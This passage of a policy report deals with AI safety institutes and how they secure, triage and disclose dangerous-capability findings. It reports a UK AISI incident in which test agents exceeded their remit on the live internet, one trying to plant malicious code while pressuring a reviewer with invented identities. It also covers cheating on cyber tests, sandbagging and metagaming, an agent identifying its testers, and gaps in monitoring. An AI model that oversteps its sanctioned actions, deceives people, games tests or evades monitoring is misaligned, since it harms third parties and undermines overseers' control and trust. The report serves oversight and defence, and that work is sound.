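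The framework leaves out government regulators and law enforcement, and it covers only closed models. Google supported the project, and the ratings are the authors' indicative judgements. Government institutes probably find it easier than private testers to vet staff and use secure buildings, but an institute that tests five companies' models is a more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service than a small firm that tests one. Hurel and colleagues concentrate on attacks and mistakes by people, and mostly set aside the possibility that a model will misbehave by itself, as one did at UK AISI two months after they published.

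### When the test itself did harm

The episode that became public on 4 August 2026 began on 25 July, during the cyber exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models, which the institute carried out to compare two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

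In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. A human maintainer rejected the code. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but the institute acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on people being careful.

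Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These figures are not reliable rates of misbehaviour. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used. This means the runs were not independent, which also makes the test a less reliable measure of skill.

UK AISI had left the internet connection open to let the agents fetch the tools a human attacker would have, so the agents had not escaped. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them to stay away from real people. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models, and wrote that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

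UK AISI had some warning before it discovered the incident. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name, a human operator's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research. On 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The April finding also matters for confidentiality, because an agent that can learn this information and reach the internet could pass it on.

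On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. By then the agents' behaviour had been going on for up to three days, because no system monitored their actions in real time.

After pausing its highest-risk cyber evaluations, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had made three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. First, testers now have to justify internet access case by case, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach. Second, live monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task. Third, the institute has redesigned its tests to limit in advance what a misbehaving agent could do, and it checks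 that each task can be solved by the intended route.

The pause lasted about two months, which is a long time for an early-warning body when open models catch up with closed ones within months. The new controls may also make the tests less realistic, since real attackers can use the whole internet. If an agent fails because it couldn't download a common tool, the institute may underestimate the model.

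Some risk remains after these changes, which UK AISI described as a first phase. Live monitoring can miss an action that looks like part of the task. On 28 September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown. Telling an agent to leave real people alone is still worthwhile, but the test environment has to be safe even if the agent ignores the instruction.

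### What companies can ask of a tester

After the incident, a developer could reasonably wonder whether UK AISI could contain a model with its filters off. Developers were reconsidering outside tests at about the same time. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story, reported that Anthropic had paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models for roughly a month and then restarted it with stricter safeguards. Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* reported that OpenAI would review the conditions for stopping a test and how it assesses testers' requests for internet access.

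This scrutiny matters because the institute relies on the companies' goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out. So far, there is no good evidence that the institute has lost access because of the incident. The White House did ask OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. But a senior US official cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) said this was the policy for every new frontier model from an American company.

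UK AISI's handling of the incident counts in its favour. It published an account a week after the discovery and admitted its own errors. Before publishing, it told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, about the incident and worked with the platform to notify the users the model had contacted. OpenAI was much slower to notify Australia of the Medicare breach. UK AISI also planned an independent review by METR, though they had not agreed on its scope when the report came out.

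Future access agreements should cover containment as well as confidentiality. They could specify which filters will be disabled, whether the agent can reach the internet, who monitors it and who can stop the test. They should also let the institute warn anyone an agent has attacked, without waiting for the developer's permission, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise delay the warning.

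## Deciding which findings matter and how urgently

Once an institute can keep findings safe, it has to triage them, which means sorting them by credibility, severity and urgency to decide who must act and how soon. Most findings need only a note in a file, but a few justify calling the cyber agency the same day. Triage is harder for AI capabilities than for most software flaws because the institute usually has to judge a danger before it has harmed anyone, using a test that only partly resembles the real world.

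### Five questions

Staff first have to establish whether a finding is real. A model that finds the answer in a badly hidden file hasn't shown that it can hack, and UK AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers can read the transcripts, check the set-up for faults and repeat the test, preferably with a second team that has built its own version.

Repeating a check helps most when serious dangers are rare. Suppose an institute gets 1,000 reports a year and ten of them describe a serious new danger. Its first check catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless reports, or about 50. Only 15% of the flagged reports are serious. A second check of those reports, with the same error rates, raises the share to about 77% but misses roughly one more serious report. The gain is much smaller if both checks share a source of error, such as a faulty test network.

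The next step is to compare the capability with what an attacker could already do using a search engine, ordinary hacking tools and the models on sale. An institute that looked only for new abilities would underrate tools that strengthen existing kinds of attack. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the NCSC, the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with tools that "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper, larger and more persistent.

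Severity depends on how many people the harm could reach and whether they could recover from it. Nobody can recall a released pathogen, whereas a company can restore its files from a backup after a break-in. Developers' own risk levels are a useful starting point. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't cover what the victims stand to lose, so the institute has to judge that itself.

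The danger also depends on who can get the capability. At first only the developer's staff have it, then perhaps a group of vetted users, then paying customers behind safeguards, and finally anyone who can run a downloaded model. Safeguards slow this spread but don't stop it. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI also monitors high-risk users more closely, which makes repeated attempts riskier for them. No provider can monitor users this way for an open-weight model such as the Chinese GLM-5.2, as Axios noted in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

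Finally, staff need to estimate how long defenders have before the capability spreads. A milder capability that anyone will be able to download next month may need attention sooner than a serious one that will stay inside one company for two years, since the longer period leaves time for a careful plan.

### The decision tree for software flaws

Security teams face a similar problem on a much larger scale, since they know of far more software flaws than they can fix at once. Many have ranked flaws by a severity score from zero to ten. But a single number doesn't show why a flaw is urgent, and a flaw that is a nuisance for a shop may be an emergency for a hospital. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers a short series of questions, each with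 two or three options, and every combination of answers leads to a decision. CISA published its own version in 2022.

| CISA's question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No sign of it; a method is public; attackers are using it |
| Can an attacker automate the attack? | No; yes |
| How much control does the attacker gain? | Partial; total |
| How badly would it affect essential work and public well-being? | Low; medium; high |

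These answers can combine in 36 ways, and CISA assigned each combination one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the ordinary round of updates, and "Track*" means doing the same while monitoring the flaw more closely. "Attend" means supervisors should get involved and have the flaw fixed sooner than usual. "Act" means the organisation's leaders should have the flaw fixed as soon as possible. If attackers are already using a flaw in automated attacks, and it gives them total control of an essential service, the outcome is "Act".

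The method is "stakeholder-specific" because software makers, the organisations that run the software, and coordinators each have their own decision tree. In the coordinators' tree, staff ask, among other things, whether the report is credible, whether it is already public, and how many suppliers the flaw affects. They then decline the case, track it or coordinate a response. A safety institute faces a very similar decision. A tree also makes disagreements easier to settle, because two analysts who reach different outcomes can find the question they answered differently.

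The 2024 American plan for reporting dangerous capabilities recommended building a tree of this kind for AI. It proposed that NIST, or an outside body such as the Software Engineering Institute or the Frontier Model Forum, work with developers and agencies on a common language for reports and triage. The plan left it to them to choose the questions in the tree. The classified threshold for covered frontier models doesn't fill this gap, because it only determines which models are covered.

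CISA's question about whether a flaw has been exploited would be a poor fit for AI. A software flaw that nobody has exploited can often wait. But an institute that receives a report before a model's release will rarely have evidence of attacks, and if it waits for some, it loses the lead time that made the report valuable. A decision tree for AI should be based on who can get the capability and how soon.

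### The Zero Energy test

In its most alarming cyber result so far, UK AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

The network, called Zero Energy, imitates the IT systems of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. In its earlier simulated networks, the institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. It left none in Zero Energy and followed many standard defensive practices, so models had to find their own way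 through.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail sometimes, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in 12 out of 12 independent runs about one time in twenty.

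Besides running through known techniques, both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this before in its simulated networks.

Earlier models had struggled with an easier test, The Last Ones. It is a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines, with a planted route of 32 steps that UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos succeeded in three of ten runs at first and a later version in six of ten, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. The later Mythos version also broke into Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten runs. Progress since April has clearly been fast, but these figures can't be used to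 calculate a rate of improvement, because UK AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details several limits of the test. UK AISI ran the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer can do today.

Zero Energy also had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders, which probably matters a lot. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate assessment by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The largest gains were therefore in skills that help in Zero Energy, while a network with alert defenders would also test evasion, which hardly improved.

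A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively began as attackers with a foothold in the network. The institute plans to test attacks from outside and from a foothold separately in the next version. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

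Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with UK AISI's result. The two organisations may have defined "hardened" differently, and the models Irregular tested may not have started with a foothold. The evidence strongly supports the claim that these models can cheaply take over a reasonably well-defended network once they are inside it. There is weaker evidence that they can get in from outside, and none of it shows whether they could stay hidden from an active security team. UK AISI also calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might do better with better tools or more time.

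### Calculating the lead time

If the release of a comparable open-weight model marks the end of defenders' lead time, the calculation is simple:

lead time = warning before release + delay until open-weight models catch up

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long open models trail closed ones by finding an older closed model that performed about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched two closed models from February, a delay of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a delay of just under seven months.

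Other measurements are broadly consistent with these. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months earlier. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a delay of 5.7 months for an earlier model in the same series, GLM-5.

The table adds different amounts of warning to UK AISI's delay of four to seven months.

| When the institute is told | Warning before release | Total lead time |
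|---|---|---|
| At release | None | 4 to 7 months |
| One month before release | 1 month | 5 to 8 months |
| When internal use begins, if that is three months before release | 3 months | 7 to 10 months |

The three months of internal use are an assumption, and the real period varies by model. Even so, notifying an institute at the start of internal use would lengthen the shortest estimate by three-quarters. OpenAI, like Anthropic, already checks its models before internal use. The models must pass an alignment evaluation, and OpenAI could notify an institute then.

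Recent warning periods have been shorter. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it released the model with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. If the institutes learned of the finding when the public did, they had 27 days' warning. UK AISI began four days of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November, as Constantin reported, so a warning that began with those tests would have added only a week before OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November.

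In the Zero Energy case, the lead time should be counted from GPT-6 Astra, because it was the first model on sale that could break into the network. Four to seven months from 3 September is early January to early April 2027. When UK AISI published its result on 1 December, outside defenders had about one to four months left. The institute may have warned some of them privately earlier, but those who relied on the public report had already lost three months.

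These dates could be too early or too late. UK AISI cautioned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the delay could be longer this time. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model seven months older, which also suggests a longer delay for long, complicated attacks. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Criminals could also get the capability sooner through theft, a jailbreak or a careless competitor.

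A model that catches up may also be cheaper to use. UK AISI put the cost of one long run on its simulated networks at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The weaker model might need many more attempts, but an attacker can afford them at that price.

The calculation applies only to cyber capabilities. UK AISI said that its results support no conclusions about other fields, and the delay could be quite different in biology.

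### The biology trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one of the most careful tests so far of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little experience attempted tasks that together resemble part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet.

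The AI models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

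This trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few people completed the whole sequence that a trial of this size would usually have missed even a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10%. The range for individual tasks includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit.

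The models have also changed a lot since then. In June 2025, the month the trial began, OpenAI was preparing for models that would reach its "High" threshold for biology. Its GPT-6.2 system card has separate evaluations for the higher "Critical" threshold, though this doesn't mean the model reached it. Agents can now carry out long technical tasks by themselves as well as answer questions. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on whether coding agents could re-create specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, a developer gains less from restricting access to such a tool.

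Hong and colleagues published their result about six months after the laboratory work ended, and by December 2026 it was well over a year old. An institute should record which models a trial tested and set a date for repeating it. Otherwise officials may keep citing a reassuring result about models that few people still use.

### An illustrative tree for AI capabilities

The following tree is only an illustration, and no agency uses it. "Record" means filing the report. "Watch" means repeating the test when the next leading model appears. "Prepare" means sending the report to the responsible agency within a week and asking for a plan. "Act" means contacting that agency the same day and telling senior officials.

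| Question | Yes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the finding real? | Go to 2 | Record | Retest within a week |
| 2. Does the capability make serious misuse possible, or much cheaper or faster, compared with existing tools? | Go to 3 | Record | Watch |
| 3. Could misuse kill people or disrupt essential services? | Go to 4 | Watch | Go to 4 |
| 4. Can people outside a vetted group already use it? | Act | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
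| 5. Do defenders need longer than the remaining lead time? | Act | Prepare | Act |

In the Zero Energy case, the finding is real if the institute limits it to attackers who already have a foothold. The answer to question 2 is also yes, since a median run costs $168 and needs no human expert. Hospitals and utilities depend on similar networks, so misuse could disrupt essential services. The answer to question 4 is unclear because the public versions have safeguards, but determined users may get around some of them. The institute has to answer question 5 separately for each main group of defenders. With one to four months remaining, a hospital that has to replace old machines has too little time, so the outcome is "Act". A software company that can repair its products within two weeks would get "Prepare".

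For the biology trial, the answer to question 1 is yes, because the researchers registered their methods in advance and assigned people at random. The answer to question 2 is unclear because the plausible range is wide, so the outcome is "Watch" and a new trial with current models. If the trial had found a large benefit, the outcome would have been "Act" at question 4, because the public could already use AI models of that generation. Some biosecurity specialists might reasonably want an unclear result in biology to go straight to question 3, since a pandemic would be much worse than a network failure.

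The tree's main weakness is that almost every cyber finding about the newest models could end in "Act", because few large organisations can improve their defences within months. Agencies that receive an urgent call about every new model will soon stop treating the calls as urgent. The institute could reduce this problem by also asking whether a finding changes what defenders should do. If GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into the same network as GPT-6 Astra for less money, updating the existing warning may be enough.

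### Missed dangers

Once testers have ruled out cheating, a model's success on a test is usually stronger evidence of what it can do than a failure, because a model can fail despite having the ability being tested, while passing without that ability is much harder.

One reason a failure can be misleading is that the model may have recognised the test and deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A model doesn't need an obvious clue to recognise a test. The agent that identified UK AISI from inside a closed test environment in April did so even though staff had tried to hide that information. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how the test works or what the grader wants as well as about the task. In December 2025 UK AISI described an exercise that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

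Testers with deep enough access can also train the model briefly on a few correct solutions. If its score rises by more than so little training could explain, it probably had the skill already. Whether the model recognizes a test matters less for a result like Zero Energy, because a model that knew the network was a simulation still had to break into it. It matters much more for tests of conduct, where a model may behave well only because it believes someone is watching.

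More often, the model is trying but the testers haven't given it enough time or computing power, or the right tools. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks. When researchers reran its failed tasks with a limit of ten million tokens (the units of text a model processes), the same model's horizon rose to 10.5 hours.

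An institute with little money may underestimate what a state or a rich criminal group could do with the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy, for example, but UK AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Every report of a failure should give the test's budget, and staff should ideally try at least two budgets to see whether a larger one still raises the score.

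Tests also stop being useful when models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The Italian website noze, in a piece also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, pointed out that the model scored 39% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model could exploit any flaw. The first test also can't show whether a later model is better.

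Zero Energy already has this problem. The next leading model may also succeed in every run, and UK AISI could then compare it with GPT-6.2 Astra only on time and cost. Those measures are still informative, since the median cost fell by 61% and the median time by 64% between the two Astra models. But they wouldn't show whether a new model could defeat an active security team, and building another network might take months.

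### False alarms

Recent warnings about AI and cyber attacks show how hard it can be to recognise a false alarm. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that by late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The same was true in early November, when the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

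Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The June warning, which could have looked exaggerated for most of the autumn, now looks at least partly right. The repairs it helped prompt may also have prevented some attacks that would have confirmed it.

An institute can't avoid every false alarm without missing real dangers. If a response costs £10 million and would prevent £1 billion in damage from a real danger, it is worth making whenever the chance of that danger is above 1%. The policy would still break even if 99 out of 100 warnings were wrong. But this calculation leaves out the trust lost with each false alarm. A hospital manager who has rebuilt a network for nothing may ignore the next warning. To limit that loss, the institute could state with each warning how confident it is, when it expects the danger to arrive and what evidence would lead it to withdraw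 the warning.

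## Passing warnings to those who can act

A warning protects nobody until it reaches people who can act on it, but anyone who receives it may leak it. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it before a fix is ready. The chance of a leak is about 10% with ten recipients, 63% with 100, and more than 99% with 500. A coordinator therefore has good reason to give full details to a few people and tell everyone else only what they need in order to act.

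### Who hears, and how much

In a hypothetical case, an institute tests an unreleased model and finds that it can take over a typical hospital network, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a popular remote-access program. The program's maker can patch the flaw, but no similar patch exists for the model's ability to take over networks, so the institute has two different messages to send. The order below is a reasonable default, not an official procedure.

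The institute should normally warn the developer on the first day, because the developer can postpone the release, restrict access, guard the weights more closely and stop using the model internally. The developer needs the transcripts to reproduce the result, so it also learns how the institute's test works. The institute should not contact the developer first if the finding concerns the developer's own conduct. If an employee has reported that managers are hiding a result, a call to the company could expose the employee before anyone has secured the evidence.

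The institute should warn the cyber agency on the same day, whether or not the developer agrees. The agency needs the full method so that it can look for the technique in real attacks and compare it with intelligence on hostile groups. A developer may worry, as it might with the NSA, that the agency will use the technique itself.

The health department also needs an early warning in this case, because it may know which hospitals run old machines and can plan to move patients. If the finding were about biology, the department would lead the response. It could alert laboratories, ask DNA suppliers to tighten their screening and start work on tests or vaccines. Only a few named specialists should see a biological method, and other officials can work from a description of the threat and the countermeasures.

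The maker of the remote-access program needs an exact description of the flaw and a working demonstration before its customers hear anything, but it doesn't need to know which model found the flaw. Publishing a fix for open-source software reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the new code with the old. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they told Cybersecurity Dive that AI-generated bug reports have overwhelmed them, though some of the reports are startlingly accurate. A coordinator that checks a report and proposes a repair helps them much more than one that only forwards it. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* aims to have the agency, the software maker and the person who reported the flaw disclose it at the same time.

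Hospitals, power companies and other owners of critical infrastructure should usually hear about the flaw when the fix is ready. They should hear about the model's general ability sooner, so they can disconnect old machines, cut back remote logins and rehearse working without computers. They need to know what to do and by when, but not how the attack works. The institute should assume a message to thousands of operators will become public. Operators also take a risk if they reply with a list of their own weak points. Mary Alexander Myers, a lawyer at Jones Day, told Global Finance that companies should assume others could obtain what they share, "including regulators, litigants, and insurers".

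Rival developers can check whether their own models have the same ability and add similar safeguards. They need the result and perhaps the test to do this, but not details of how the model was trained. Telling them is commercially sensitive because news of a competitor's strong unreleased model might make them rush their own. An institute with access to several companies' models can avoid part of this problem by running the same test on all of them without saying why.

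Ministers need an early warning when only they can make the decision, such as whether to spend emergency money or call another head of government. One page is enough to cover the danger, how sure the institute is and what it wants them to decide. They don't need the technical method. The institute should inform ministers and the cyber agency at the same time, without waiting for ministers' approval to call the agency. A minister may also want to delay or speed up publication for political reasons.

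The public should get the technical details last, but a general warning can go out early when there are too many defenders to contact privately. Britain issued such a warning in April 2026. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that UK AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber attack than any model it had tested before. On 15 April, two ministers told business leaders that new models were becoming capable of work that had needed rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, in *AI cyber threats*). In the *Financial Times*, NCSC head Richard Horne urged organisations to raise their basic level of security.

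The ministers' letter also encouraged businesses to join the NCSC's Early Warning service, which alerts members to potential attacks, according to the law firm Wiggin. Advice like this contains almost nothing an attacker could use, but it may change little at companies that have ignored similar advice before.

### Gold Eagle

The United States has a dedicated channel for software flaws that AI finds. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The administration announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was already receiving and validating flaws.

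Gold Eagle is the name of the clearinghouse and, since August, also of a software tool that CISA and the Treasury released for it. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), the tool helps validate incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, an online platform the government runs with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Engineers from government and industry are then supposed to decide which flaws are most urgent and fix them. Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE.

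The clearinghouse also coordinates the search for flaws. If ten companies use their models to check the same code, its maintainer may get ten reports of the same flaw while other software goes unchecked. Gold Eagle is meant to spread the search across more software, with a focus on open-source projects. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", since AI is finding more flaws than organisations can repair.

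It isn't clear who runs Gold Eagle from day to day. The Record reported that it was based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't specified which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. By September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) said the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War managed it together.

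The order doesn't mention CAISI in connection with the clearinghouse, and NIST's consulting role covers only the separate framework for covered frontier models. CAISI's staff may help informally, but a developer with an urgent software flaw to report would have no reason to contact them first.

Gold Eagle is also a poor fit for most of what CAISI learns, because it handles flaws in particular programs. The institute in the hypothetical case could send it the remote-access flaw but not the finding that the model can take over hospital networks. That finding would belong under the framework for covered models. The Next Web reported that the White House had completed the framework on time but would not release it, even though the framework itself isn't classified. A finding about biology would need another route.

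Several obstacles could limit the clearinghouse's usefulness. It can coordinate repairs but can't order a company to make one. It also competes with Akrites, which the Linux Foundation created with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and with Athena, which the security vendor Chainguard runs with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. The administration didn't name Gold Eagle's participating companies at the July launch, though Anthropic has said it would join. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

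Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expects the most benefit for small operators such as local governments, which may lack the means to find flaws themselves. That depends on larger companies reporting what they find. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that report voluntarily. He thought they might hesitate most over flaws that don't yet have a fix, which are also the flaws where early reports are most useful.

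Much of the existing protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory penalties when they share information about cyber threats and defences. In February Congress extended the Act only to 30 September 2026, and a senior White House official said at the launch that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Wiley advised companies to consider whether contracts could protect them if the Act lapsed or didn't fully cover Gold Eagle. Contracts would be an incomplete substitute because they can't give a company immunity from lawsuits by people who aren't party to them.

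A leak from Gold Eagle could be very damaging, because an attacker could use its database of unrepaired flaws to break into software that thousands of organisations use. In July the administrators were already collecting flaws but were still building a system to distribute them without leaks. Building that system first would have been safer, but the flaws were arriving anyway. The launch statements gave no figures for flaws fixed or repair times, so there is little basis yet for judging whether the programme works.

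### HAWK, PHP and the value of a private warning

Two disclosures in 2026 help show when private coordination gains time. In the first, a model broke HAWK, a digital signature scheme that nobody was using. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for signatures meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published on 28 July, describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

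The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. A scheme that drops from 128 bits to 64 was infeasible to break before, but a well-funded attacker might now manage it. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

Such a quick withdrawal could mean that Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in advance, or that they could check the published version within a day. The dates fit either explanation. Advance notice would have made little difference to anyone's safety, because HAWK had no users, but it could have let the designers catch a mistake in the attack before it became public.

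The announcement was also a warning about the model. A general-purpose system had found a weakness that specialists had missed for two years, and withdrawing HAWK did not remove that ability. Designers of other schemes now have reason to run the same kind of search before an attacker does. For them, quick publication was better than keeping the finding private for long, because no coordinator could have listed everyone who needed to know.

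By contrast, an estimated 70% of websites use PHP. Security researchers found two critical flaws in the programming language during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and reported them. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. PHP's maintainers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, many people feared in the meantime that attackers with AI would identify the flaws before the maintainers could finish. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

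The private period ended early but still seems to have been worthwhile, because it let the maintainers start on the repair. The lack of mass attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because five days is a short time, a careful intruder might go unnoticed for months, and limiting access may have prevented some attacks.

Private coordination therefore gains the most time when many people depend on something that a small group can repair quickly. This was true of PHP but not of HAWK. Even for PHP, a long period of secrecy would have been risky, because attackers with comparable models might have found the same flaws. A hint about where to look makes their search much easier. From the first day, a coordinator should prepare for a leak by having a temporary workaround and a public statement ready before the permanent fix.

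A model's ability to take over company networks is poorly suited to long secrecy, because too many organisations would have to respond and no single repair would protect them. A short period of secrecy would still give the cyber agency time to prepare advice and the developer time to restrict the model.

### The letter of 29 November

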